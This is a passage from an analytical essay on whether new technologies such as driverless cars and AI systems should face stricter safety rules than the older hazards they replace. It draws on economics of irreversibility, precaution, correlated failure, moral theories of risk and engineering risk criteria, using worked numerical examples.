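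Shavell's example assumes that someone will build the new factory whatever the rule is. But a strict rule can make new equipment so expensive that owners keep what they have, which is called the Gruenspecht effect. Suppose a new factory would do $40,000 of expected harm without the rule and $35,000 with it. If the owner of the old factory decides not to replace it because of the rule, the expected harm stays at $49,000.

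A government could avoid this by making all owners, old and new, pay for the harm they cause. Shavell shows that owners would then replace their equipment at the right time without any exemption. However, that solution holds everyone to the same rule, so it does not support a stricter one for newcomers.

### How long old equipment lasts

An exemption for existing equipment is easier to defend if it will soon stop mattering. If all new equipment has to meet the stricter rule, the rule will eventually cover everything as the old equipment wears out, and no one will be forced to scrap equipment that still works.

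The harm old equipment does in the meantime depends on how fast owners retire it. If they retire 10% of what remains each year, nine-tenths will be gone after 22 years. At 5% a year, that takes 45 years, and the old equipment does 20 times its first year's harm in total. More than 40% of the 1977 American coal boilers were still running in 2018, so their average retirement rate was at most 2.2% a year. At a steady 2.2%, closing nine-tenths of them would take about a century.

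Some exempt products do not wear out. A chemical can stay on sale for as long as people buy it, and the EU's exemption for AI systems covers new copies of an old design. Shavell adds that an exemption can lead companies to start a harmful activity early to qualify. For example, a company with a half-finished AI hiring program has a reason to get it onto the European market before December 2027.

The argument fails most clearly when the old hazard is human error. Older drivers give up their licences, but every year new drivers pass the same test and take their place. A strict rule for driverless cars will therefore cover all traffic only if those cars replace human drivers, and a stricter rule may delay that. The government could also make the roads safer by raising the standard for new human drivers, but it would then be regulating the old hazard directly, and the argument was appealing because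 it seemed to make that unnecessary.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can be worth a lot when a mistake would be permanent. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, working separately, analysed decisions such as whether to develop wild land. The value of the land in its natural state is uncertain, but people will know more later. Development cannot be undone, so waiting keeps both options open. A planner who just compares the average outcomes of developing and preserving will therefore undervalue leaving the land alone for now.

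Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value, which OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the expected gain from waiting compared with the better of the two choices available today. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that it does not depend on a dislike of risk. The basic result applies to all-or-nothing decisions. Economists have found exceptions when planners can choose how much to develop, although *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the result holds more widely than most had thought.

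In an invented example, a new medical implant will be useful for two years, until something better replaces it. There is a 70% chance that it is sound and will save 100 lives a year, and a 30% chance that it has a hidden defect and will cause a net loss of 150 lives a year. Surgeons cannot safely remove it. Laboratory tests will show within a year whether it has the defect.

- Approve now: the implant saves an expected 70 − 45 = 25 lives a year, or 50 over two years.
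- Wait for the tests: it saves nobody in the first year. In the second, the regulator approves it only if it is sound, which saves an expected 0.7 × 100 = 70 lives.

Immediate approval would do more good than harm, but waiting would save 20 more lives on average, a gain known as the quasi-option value.

Now suppose that the defect shows up only in patients, not in laboratory tests. The regulator learns nothing by waiting a year, and if it then approves the implant, it saves an expected 25 lives instead of 50. Fisher emphasises that delay is valuable only if the decision maker learns something from it and can still act on what they learn.

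A limited release can provide the missing information. Suppose that giving the implant to 10% of patients for a year would certainly reveal any defect. This saves an expected 2.5 lives in the first year and 70 in the second, when everyone gets the implant if it is sound. The first 10% must keep the implant even if it is defective, which lowers the expected total by 4.5 lives, to 68. The table also includes a drug with the same benefits and risks, which patients can stop taking.

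| Expected lives saved over two years | Approve for everyone now | Wait a year | Release to 10% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant, laboratory tests reveal the defect | 50 | 70 | 68 |
| Implant, only use reveals the defect | 50 | 25 | 68 |
| Drug, only use reveals the defect | 95 | 25 | 72.5 |

Full approval is best for the drug because the regulator can withdraw it after the first year if it proves defective. With these numbers, full approval remains the best choice as long as the chance of a defect is below 40%. Above that, the 10% release saves more lives because it exposes fewer people and is just as certain to reveal a defect. It is better than refusing the drug until the chance of a defect reaches 88%. If the regulator could learn nothing from the first year, it should refuse the drug whenever the chance of a defect is above 40%.

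Gans (2024) reaches similar conclusions about AI in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, people discover harm only by using AI, and they are less likely to discover it if few people use it. If they can stop using it later, the best policy is therefore to adopt it fully or not at all. If they can't, a limited start is best when the chance of harm falls in a middle range. He contrasts this with *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), which recommends gradual adoption. In that paper's model, society learns about the risks over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

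The value of a small release depends on how much use it takes to expose the harm. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of people who use the product. Under that assumption, a 10% release of the implant would miss a real defect nine times out of ten and save about 32 lives in expectation. The best first step would be to give the implant to 78% of patients, which would save about 52, barely more than full approval would.

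Small releases work best for detecting harms that appear quickly and often. If 30,000 people use a product and none of them dies from it, the regulator can be about 95% confident that the risk of death is below 1 in 10,000, but it learns almost nothing about whether the product causes a cancer that takes 20 years to develop.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a rule along these lines in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator either allows an AI system's release or first requires a test on a limited number of users. If it requires a test, it uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release. They argue that a tax on harm would work less well, because developers may be more optimistic about their systems than the regulator is, and the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026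 as an example of a limited test, though the company chose that restriction itself. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans also prefers small experiments to a pause in development.

All of this relies on a clear distinction between mistakes that can be undone and mistakes that cannot, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. The deaths of patients while a regulator waits are as irreversible as deaths caused by a bad implant. The OECD similarly notes that postponing climate action avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but warming and its damage continue in the meantime.

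Defenders of waiting are right that their method already counts the losses from delay, as the implant example does, but this means they have to do the calculation each time. The gain from waiting may also be small. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

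### Precaution and the risks of delay

The precautionary principle turns the case for waiting into a general rule, usually without the calculation. Wansley quotes two versions. The Wingspread statement of 1998 calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The more modest Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Neither passage requires the maker of a new product to prove that it is safe.

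Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle, taken literally, is paralysing because refusing a new technology can also threaten health. A regulator that followed it strictly could neither approve driverless cars, because they might kill people, nor keep them off the road, because human drivers might kill more. People do not feel paralysed because they pay more attention to losses from something new than to benefits they never receive. Wansley adds that a society that banned every potentially risky technology might have no antibiotics, air travel or mobile phones.

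In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener argue that a measure that reduces one risk often increases another. They ask whether the new risk is of the same kind and whether it falls on the same people. If a ban on driverless cars prevents some deaths from software errors but leads to more deaths from drunk driving, the harm is of the same kind and falls on road users in both cases, so the regulator can largely compare the numbers. Japan's reactor closures were harder to judge because they reduced the radiation risk for people near the plants but exposed others to the cold because they could not afford the higher heating bills.

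Some defenders of precaution reply that such trade-offs are rare and that regulators usually weigh money against health. Wansley thinks this is wrong for e-cigarettes and driverless cars, whether or not it is true in general. It is also wrong for any AI system that takes over work in which people already make dangerous mistakes.

A narrower form of precaution is defensible despite these objections. Sunstein himself has written that policymakers should be willing to give something up to keep their options open. Caution therefore makes sense when approving a product would rule out more future choices than refusing it. If the regulator can reverse either decision, uncertainty alone is no reason to favour the old hazard.

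### Temporary bans with experiments

An ordinary ban prevents people from learning how a product performs in use. Wansley proposes to address this with temporary bans, each paired with an experiment. To impose one, an agency would have to show only that a serious risk was plausible, meaning consistent with the existing evidence. The fear that fluoride in drinking water causes disease would fail that test, although voters in Portland, Oregon, rejected fluoridation by 60% to 40% in 2013.

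The agency would then assign people or sites at random to use the technology, to use it with some safeguard, or to go without it. It would ban or restrict the technology everywhere else until the experiment ended. These limits would stop the comparison group from getting the technology elsewhere and keep the industry from becoming powerful enough to block a later rule. Courts could strike down a ban that was too long or too broad, but would defer to the agency on the design of the experiment. When the experiment ended, the agency would have to start making an ordinary rule or lift the ban.

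Wansley admits that this would not suit every risk. Some harms take decades to appear, and experiments with catastrophic risks may be impossible or unethical. A single experiment can also mislead, but repeating it would prolong the ban. Established companies might also lobby for bans to hold back their rivals. Wansley replies that such companies often prefer to join a growing market, as tobacco companies did when they bought e-cigarette makers. This is only partly reassuring, because a company that plans to join later may still welcome a ban that gives it time to catch up.

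The ban also leaves everyone outside the experiment exposed to the old hazard. In the table above, restricting the drug to 10% of patients saves an expected 72.5 lives, while approving it for everyone saves 95. The restriction is worth this loss only if a defect is more likely than in that example, or if the regulator would otherwise struggle to withdraw the product. Withdrawal could be physically difficult, as with the implant, or the industry could have enough political influence to keep a harmful product on sale.

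Wansley wants governments to control the testing of driverless cars, though he does not think a randomised experiment is necessary. He wants this partly to protect the technology. A careless company could cause a shocking crash, and the public reaction could lead to laws that hold back its safer competitors. On this view, strict rules at the start could bring safer cars into wide use sooner. Americans became more afraid of self-driving cars around the time of Uber's fatal crash in 2018, but it is hard to predict whether such fear will persist or lead to lasting restrictions.

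### When every copy can fail at once

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, while thousands of cars that run the same software can make the same mistake on the same day. Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world.

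Two hypothetical fleets have 10,000 cars each. Every car has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a failure that seriously injures one person, so each fleet injures 10 people a year on average. In the first fleet, the cars fail independently, and the number of injuries will be between 3 and 18 in 99 years out of 100. In the second, a shared flaw makes all the cars fail together or not at all, so nobody is injured in 999 years out of 1,000 and 10,000 people are injured in the remaining year.

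Most real systems would fall in between, but even a weak correlation between failures makes the yearly number of injuries much more variable. If the correlation between any two cars' failures is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 32.

The difference should matter when a large accident does more damage than many small ones put together. Suppose the injuries are fatal without treatment, and hospitals save 90% of the people they treat but can treat only 500 at a time. In the first fleet, one injured person a year dies on average. If the second fleet fails, 9,550 of the 10,000 injured die, an average of nearly 10 deaths a year. The second fleet therefore kills almost ten times as many people, although both injure the same number on average. A regulator that sets its limit on deaths and estimates them properly will account for this without a special penalty for simultaneous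 failures.

Money can run out in the same way. A company that can compensate 10 victims every year may go bankrupt if 10,000 claim at once, leaving most of them with nothing.

Shared failures also make a good safety record less informative. A few years of driving would give a fairly accurate estimate of the first fleet's injury rate. The second fleet has a 99% chance of going ten years without an injury. If its flaw were ten times as likely to cause a failure, the fleet would injure 100 people a year on average but still have a 90% chance of going ten years without an injury. The regulator therefore needs other evidence, such as tests in rare conditions or proof that a separate backup system works. This justifies asking for more proof from the second fleet even if both face the same limit on harm.

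In other cases it makes little difference whether the failures are shared. Suppose an AI program misses 50 cancers a year because it cannot recognise a rare type, while tired radiologists miss 50 a year of various types. If the delays in treatment are equally harmful, so are the two sets of mistakes. It may be unfair that the program's errors all fall on patients with the same disease, but that is a separate objection.

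Companies can also repair many copies at once. When a company finds a flaw in one car, it can correct the whole fleet with an update, while human drivers learn very little from another driver's mistake. This may make a shared system safer over time than separate ones if its flaws show up gradually. An update can't help if every car fails before anyone notices the problem, and it may introduce a new flaw.

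Regulators can reduce this danger by requiring companies to update a small part of the fleet first, keep an independent backup, or avoid relying on a single model for an essential service. These measures address shared failure more directly than a stricter limit on average harm does. If the flaw in the second fleet were one-tenth as likely to cause a failure, the fleet would injure only one person a year on average, but it could still injure 10,000 in a day.

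The danger of shared failure comes from mass production and shared design, whether or not the technology is new. Thalidomide harmed children in many countries because their mothers had taken the same drug, and doctors who follow the same mistaken guideline can all harm patients in the same way. This danger can justify holding an AI model to a stricter standard than the separate people it replaces, but an old machine with the same weakness should be held to the same standard.

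## Do consent, responsibility and fairness justify stricter rules?

A new technology may kill fewer people than an old one and still wrong some of its victims. Suppose road crashes kill 100 people a year in a country of a million. Driverless cars would cut that to 40, saving 75 people who would otherwise have died but killing 15 who would otherwise have lived. If only the number of deaths matters, the country should switch. But those 15 people may have a complaint that justifies allowing the cars only if they would kill fewer than 40 people a year.

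Nobody could identify most of the 15 people who would have lived with human drivers. An investigator can establish that a driverless car killed a cyclist, but usually not whether a human driver would have killed the same cyclist that year. Each of the 40 road victims has a 15 in 40 chance of being one of those who would have lived.

### Consent and control

Drivers choose to drive and decide how carefully, so perhaps they have consented to the risk in a way that victims of a software error have not. But pedestrians, bus passengers and children in the back seat never agreed to the risk from human drivers, and they have consented to less than an adult who orders a driverless taxi.

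Requiring everyone's consent would also end human driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that you could veto my car and I could veto your coal fire, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". Fried (2015) makes a related argument in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, which is that moral principles that forbid adding up different people's gains and losses would rule out all action if applied to ordinary conduct that puts others at some risk. A lack of consent therefore cannot justify a stricter limit for driverless cars alone.

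Control is a better ground for complaint. Surveys suggest that people ask for more safety when they cannot step in, and some of them really would be less safe. Suppose that 200,000 of the million people drive very carefully and avoid dangerous roads:

| | Yearly risk of death now | Yearly risk with driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 careful people | 1 in 50,000 (4 deaths) | 1 in 25,000 (8 deaths) |
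| 800,000 others | 1 in 8,300 (96 deaths) | 1 in 25,000 (32 deaths) |

The switch doubles the careful people's risk. To leave them no worse off, driverless cars would have to kill no more than 20 people a year. This is an argument for a stricter limit, but 60 more people would die every year while the country waited for cars that safe. Each of the 800,000 others also gains more from the switch than a careful person loses, because it lowers their yearly risk by 8 in 100,000 and raises a careful person's by only 2 in 100,000. The government could instead let careful people go on driving themselves, although this would expose everyone near them to the risk they pose.

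### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) gives an example in which two strangers are drowning, and you can save both by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Most people would think this wrong, even though one more person would survive. The family tie explains part of that reaction, but many would also refuse to take the lifebuoy from a third stranger. By the same reasoning, approving driverless cars would count as killing 15 people, while refusing them would count only as letting 75 die.

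However, a regulator that approves the cars doesn't kill anyone itself. It permits a company to do something that will kill some people, as the state does when it licenses human drivers. Refusing the cars means using the law to stop people from switching to something safer, which is more like holding back a person who is about to throw a lifebuoy than like doing nothing. The regulator permits deaths either way, and it permits 60 more if it refuses the cars.

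The 15 also differ from the mother, who has a lifebuoy and will certainly die without it. If everyone on the roads faces the same risk, each of the 15 was in as much danger from human drivers as anyone else, and had as much to gain from the switch.

The distinction matters more for the company. If its car runs someone over, the company has done harm, and it cannot excuse itself by pointing to the people its other cars did not hit. A surgeon who has saved 75 patients still has to answer for killing one through carelessness. But the same is true of a human driver, so this is a reason to make the company liable, not to set it a stricter limit.

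Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, argues that avoiding physical harm should take priority over providing benefits, because death and disability take away people's basic powers to act and few benefits add anything comparable. This would be a good objection to a technology that killed 15 more people a year to make taxi rides cheaper. It is not a good reason to protect the 15 people here, because 75 others would die instead. The argument also applies equally to old and new technologies.

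### Blame for a machine's mistake

When a drunk driver kills a child, the parents can blame the driver and a court can punish him. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Their makers cannot fully predict what they will do, their users cannot control them, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. The families of the 15 might then have nobody to hold responsible for the deaths.

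After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the employee behind the wheel, who was supposed to take over if necessary but had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The software had also failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian, but only the employee was held criminally responsible, and if the car had been empty, prosecutors might have had nobody to charge.

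Still, it is hard to see why this should lower the number of deaths a country accepts. A human driver who has a first epileptic seizure at the wheel may kill someone without being to blame, and few people would say the state should therefore work harder to prevent such deaths than deaths caused by drunk drivers. The threat of punishment does make people drive more carefully, but the 100 deaths happen despite that threat.

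Lawmakers can also close much of the gap by deciding in advance who will be responsible for a crash. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a company to take responsibility for how each authorised car drives. These laws don't give a grieving family a guilty person, but they do give the family someone to claim from and companies a reason to fix faults. A regulator can reasonably keep driverless cars off the road until a company has accepted liability and shown that it can pay. Once a company has done both, the responsibility gap is no reason to reject cars that kill 40 people instead of 100.

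### Who gains and who bears the risk

A company that runs driverless cars makes money from them and its customers get a ride, but a cyclist who never uses one gets only the risk. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make decisions about it, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. A human driver has all three roles, and endangers himself when he speeds. An executive who releases flawed software helps make the decision and shares the profit but bears hardly any of the risk. If the company had to pay for the harm, a bad decision would at least cost it money.

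In the earlier paper, Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and asks what can override it. A total benefit that exceeds the total risk is not enough. Suppose a chemical factory has a gas leak. The only repairman on hand can fix it, but he would have a 90% chance of dying. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 deaths on average and releasing the gas would cause 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to put nearly the whole risk on one man.

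On the other hand, if people could only be exposed to risks that benefited them personally, all traffic would have to stop. Hansson therefore looks at the whole system of risks. I may endanger you by driving because you may do the same to me, and people who live near one factory may use the products of another. His rule allows exposing someone to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He requires the system to be equitable because a system could make everyone slightly better off and still leave the dangerous work to a lower class.

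If driverless cars cut the cyclist's risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000, she has little reason to object to this rule, though she might fairly ask the company to help pay for cycle lanes. But the same 40 deaths could be distributed very unfairly. Suppose the software often fails to recognise wheelchairs, and all 15 new victims are among the country's 10,000 wheelchair users. Their yearly risk rises by 15 in 10,000, while everyone else's falls by less than 1 in 10,000. They have a strong case for a stricter limit on deaths among wheelchair users, though not on total deaths. The company might meet it by training the software on more images of wheelchairs, or by keeping its cars off certain streets until it has done so.

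### Judging a risk beforehand or afterwards

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, offers a more exact way to compare such complaints. It holds that an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a rule only on their own behalf, so many small complaints do not add up to a big one. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of killing one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, which is wrong because none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

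Contractualists disagree about how strongly a person can object to a risk. On the "ex ante" view, a person's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a small chance of death grounds only a small complaint. On the "ex post" view, if somebody will almost certainly die, that person's complaint counts in full, even if nobody yet knows who they are. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) discusses an example by the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

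| | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| Vaccine 2 leaves each child with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying | A 1 in 1,000 chance of death | Death |
| Vaccine 3 fails for 1,000 children whose names are known | Certain death | Death |

Vaccine 2 is better than Vaccine 1 on the ex ante view but worse on the ex post view. Frick defends the ex ante view by considering one child at a time. If a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 to each child on average, which makes it the better choice for every child.

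Both views support the switch to driverless cars, at least if everyone faces the same risk. The ex ante view supports it because it improves everyone's prospects, including those of the 15. The ex post view is usually much stricter. It seems to forbid air travel, because falling debris will sooner or later maim someone on the ground, and no passenger would lose as much by staying at home. But on the roads, the 15 people who would die if the country switches and the 75 who would die if it doesn't would each lose their lives, so neither group has the stronger individual complaint. Scanlon allows such a tie to be broken by counting the people on each side, which favours the switch.

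The 15 would have a much stronger complaint if the company could have saved them cheaply, because everyone else could then have had nearly the same benefit without those deaths. On both views, the company would have been wrong to skip the precaution. This supports a stricter limit wherever extra safety is cheap, for old technologies as well as new ones.

The two views differ on compensation. Endörfer imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris from an aircraft. Ten million people like him live under flight paths, each with a 1 in a million chance of such an injury. Each of them could receive 50 cents in advance, or each person hit could receive $500,000. Beforehand, the two schemes are worth the same to someone indifferent to risk, so the ex ante view gives no reason to prefer the second. Endörfer objects that it would be callous to tell Jeb that his 50 cents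 had settled the matter.

The same objection applies to the 15. Nobody can identify them, so a fund would have to pay the families of all 40 victims. At $500,000 each, that would cost $20 million a year, or $20 per inhabitant. Money cannot fully make up for a death, but it would meet part of the complaint without the additional 60 deaths a year that would come from keeping human drivers.

Rüger has a different objection to the ex ante view. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 reinforced boxes, disfiguring the hostages inside and leaving them with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the ordinary box, the ex ante view implies that we should save her. With opaque boxes, each hostage's life has an expected value of 9.62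 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the ex ante view implies that we should let the unknown person die. Rüger cannot see why it should matter whether the glass is transparent.

A careless company that never tests whether its cars recognise wheelchairs could truthfully say that everyone's prospects looked equally good. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a complaint only for objective risk, not for our ignorance of who will suffer, although Rüger doubts that such objective chances exist. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* would count both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. A regulator can require the company to find out whom its cars are likely to hit without settling this debate. That requirement demands more proof but does not change the overall limit.

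### The reversal test

If these arguments give so little support to a stricter overall limit, people may prefer human drivers simply because they are used to them. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call such a preference status quo bias when it is irrational. They describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Offered six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group chose the one they already had, and only about 6% chose the one the other group had.

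To detect status quo bias, Bostrom and Ord propose asking people who oppose a change in one direction whether they would welcome a change in the other. Someone who does not want humans to become more intelligent, for example, probably does not want them to become less intelligent either. That person then has to explain why the present level is best. There may be a good explanation, but without one we should suspect the bias.

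The test does not fit driverless cars exactly, because a country without them cannot reduce their number. But suppose driverless cars came first, have been the norm for decades and kill 40 people a year. A company now proposes to replace them with human drivers, who get tired, drink and look at their phones, and who would kill 100 people a year. The company points out that 15 of the 40 would live. Hardly anyone would approve the change, and the 75 additional people it killed would have the same complaint that the 15 have when driverless cars replace human drivers.

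Bostrom and Ord also have a "double reversal test", which does not require imagining a different history. Suppose that a run of icy winters is about to add 60 road deaths a year, whether people or computers are driving, and the country brings in driverless cars to keep the total at its current 100. Later the winters turn mild, and deaths will fall to 40 unless the government bans the cars. It would be absurd to ban them just to keep deaths at 100. If it would be good to keep the cars, it is hard to see why introducing them now, with the same result, would be bad.

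Both tests concern only consequences, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. A person who thinks causing deaths is worse than allowing them could consistently oppose the switch in either direction. But suppose that two countries have the same roads and the same kind of people, and one started with driverless cars while the other started with human drivers. On this view, the second country should go on losing 60 more people a year than the first because of how it happened to start. The tests also assume that the figure of 40 deaths is correct, so they give no reason not to ask for proof of it, especially if all the cars could fail at once.

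### Conservatism and the cost of change

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Nebel illustrates the idea with the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later receives new ones, who do not make up for the loss. Nebel uses this idea to answer the reversal test, arguing that people can reasonably oppose change in both directions if either change would destroy something worth keeping, such as an existing way of life.

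Some people enjoy driving, take pride in doing it well and value the independence it gives them. But Bader (2013) explains in *Finding Oneself in the Other* that Cohen's bias is not absolute, and that we should still accept a sufficiently better replacement. It would be hard to argue that the pleasures of driving are worth 60 lives a year. The deaths have no value to conserve, and Nebel accepts that conservatism does not protect existing harms.

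Bader asks whether Cohen would also need a bias against bad things that already exist. That would be strange, since it might require us to replace a hazard that kills 100 people with a new one that kills 101. Conservatism may be a reason to keep some roads open to human drivers, or to keep the family doctor when a diagnostic program becomes available, but it doesn't justify holding the new technology to a stricter limit.

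The cost of changing over is a better argument. Bostrom and Ord say the United States might be right not to adopt the metric system, even though it is better, because switching would cost so much. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without cost or confusion. In that case, it no longer seems to matter that the British have always driven on the left.

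Switching to driverless cars would be expensive and could also cause deaths, for instance if machines and human drivers misjudged each other while they shared the roads. Suppose the changeover caused 150 extra deaths. If the new cars killed 40 people a year instead of 100, the lives saved would equal those deaths after two and a half years. If they killed 95, that would take 30 years, and the country might do better to wait for a safer model. A regulator can therefore reasonably require a new technology to be safer than the old one by some margin, which should be larger if the changeover is dangerous or the technology will soon be obsolete. Drivers would also lose their jobs, but the government can compensate them directly, without keeping the more dangerous cars on the road.

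## Which yardsticks can define an acceptable level of harm?

A regulator that holds old and new technologies to the same limit still has to choose that limit. Safety engineers use at least six yardsticks, and a system can pass one and fail another.

A hypothetical AI system would answer emergency calls in a country of 10 million people and decide who gets an ambulance first. Human dispatchers do this now, and their mistakes cause 200 deaths a year. The AI's mistakes would cause 120, and it would cost $100 million less a year to run.

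### No worse than the existing system

The simplest yardstick is the system already in use. Railway engineers apply it through a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), which requires a new rail system to be "globally at least as good" as any equivalent existing one (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010, *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries*). France is the rule's main user, but European engineers also used it to set safety targets for a common train control system. A 2003 French decree, quoted by the government's transport safety service STRMTG, applies the rule to the combined safety of passengers, staff and third parties.

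The AI passes because 120 deaths are fewer than 200, and it would also have passed with 199. A new system that exactly matches the old one satisfies GAMAB too, although Knochenhauer and colleagues think the words "at least" imply progress. GAMAB therefore caps harm at the existing system's level. The cap falls only if someone builds a safer system and regulators then compare later systems with it.

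### A share of other risks of death

German railways have used a rule called minimum endogenous mortality. It is based on the death rate of children aged 5 to 15, the lowest of any age group, which the rule's designers put at 2 in 10,000 a year. They assumed that a person faces 20 technical systems at once and allowed each system to add 5% to that rate, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. In the invented country, the limit would be 100 deaths a year, and both the AI and the human dispatchers fail to meet it.

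Textbooks disagree about what the starting figure measures. Knochenhauer and colleagues describe it as deaths from natural causes such as illness, while Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, describe it as deaths from technology, including work, transport and sport. The limit is the same either way, but the definition determines whether a machine is compared with disease or with other technology. The figure is also old. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 German children of that age now die each year from all causes, so a recalculated limit would be less than half as high. The rule can reduce harm over time only if someone updates it.

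The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, adopted a much stricter goal of this kind in 1986. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A parallel goal limits the risk of fatal cancer from the plant to 0.1% of the risk from other causes. The NRC put the ordinary risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit for reactor accidents is about 1 in 2 million a year. The same limit would allow the emergency-call system to cause five deaths a year.

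The 0.1% figure is a percentage of background risk, so it does not depend on how dangerous the alternative to nuclear power is. The same NRC policy sets a second goal, that the overall risk should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. A reactor could meet that goal easily if the competitor were an old coal plant. A limit based on background risk can also become looser over time. Americans were more likely to die in an accident in 2023 than in 1986, mainly because of drug overdoses, so recalculating the 0.1% goal with 2023 data would have allowed reactors to be more dangerous.

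### A fixed failure rate

Aviation regulators set a numerical limit directly. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

Regulators derived the number from the accident record, although it looks independent of the existing system. Serious accidents had been happening about once every million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse, which allowed one accident from these faults every 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each one to happen once in a billion hours. The limit began as a version of "no worse than the existing system" and then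 stayed fixed.

The invented AI would make a fatal mistake every 73 hours on average. The rate borrowed from aviation, one failure in a billion hours of operation, is one every 114,000 years, so the AI would not meet it, and neither would any human dispatcher. But an hour of operation is an odd unit for a system that serves a whole country, and the rate means little until someone decides what to count. If the regulator counted each hour once for every one of the 10 million residents, the same rate would allow about 88 deaths a year.

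Nobody can test a system for a billion hours, so aircraft engineers rely partly on independent backups. Three systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours will all fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours if their failures are unrelated, which would not be the case for three copies of one AI model.

A fixed rate gives a company no reason to improve once it has met the limit, a criticism that PTIL/PSA, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, makes of fixed criteria generally. A fixed rate also allows twice as many accidents if the number of flights doubles.

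### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators try to solve this problem by requiring companies to keep reducing risk. Employers in general have a duty to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the British nuclear regulator, ONR, retains this duty. A company must add a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk it would remove.

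Two bounds limit how far this balancing goes. The upper one is HSE's maximum of 1 in 10,000 a year for the public. Ziosi and colleagues report that the lower one is 1 in a million, below which British nuclear regulation treats the risk as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the company must show that further reductions are not reasonably practicable. Workers may face more risk than the public, up to 1 in 1,000 a year under the general limits that Knochenhauer and colleagues list.

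The AI's average risk of 1.2 in 100,000 falls between the bounds, so whether it is acceptable depends on what else the operator could do to reduce it. Suppose staff could recheck every call the AI rates as not urgent. This would prevent 25 deaths a year and cost $90 million. If preventing a death is worth $3 million, the benefit is $75 million, and the cost is 1.2 times the benefit.

HSE (2025) does not define "gross", but Haugen and Rausand report that a cost may have to be ten times the benefit to count as gross when the risk is close to the upper bound. A factor of 1.2 is hardly gross by any definition, so the operator would have to add the checks. They would cut deaths to 95 a year, which also meets the German limit.

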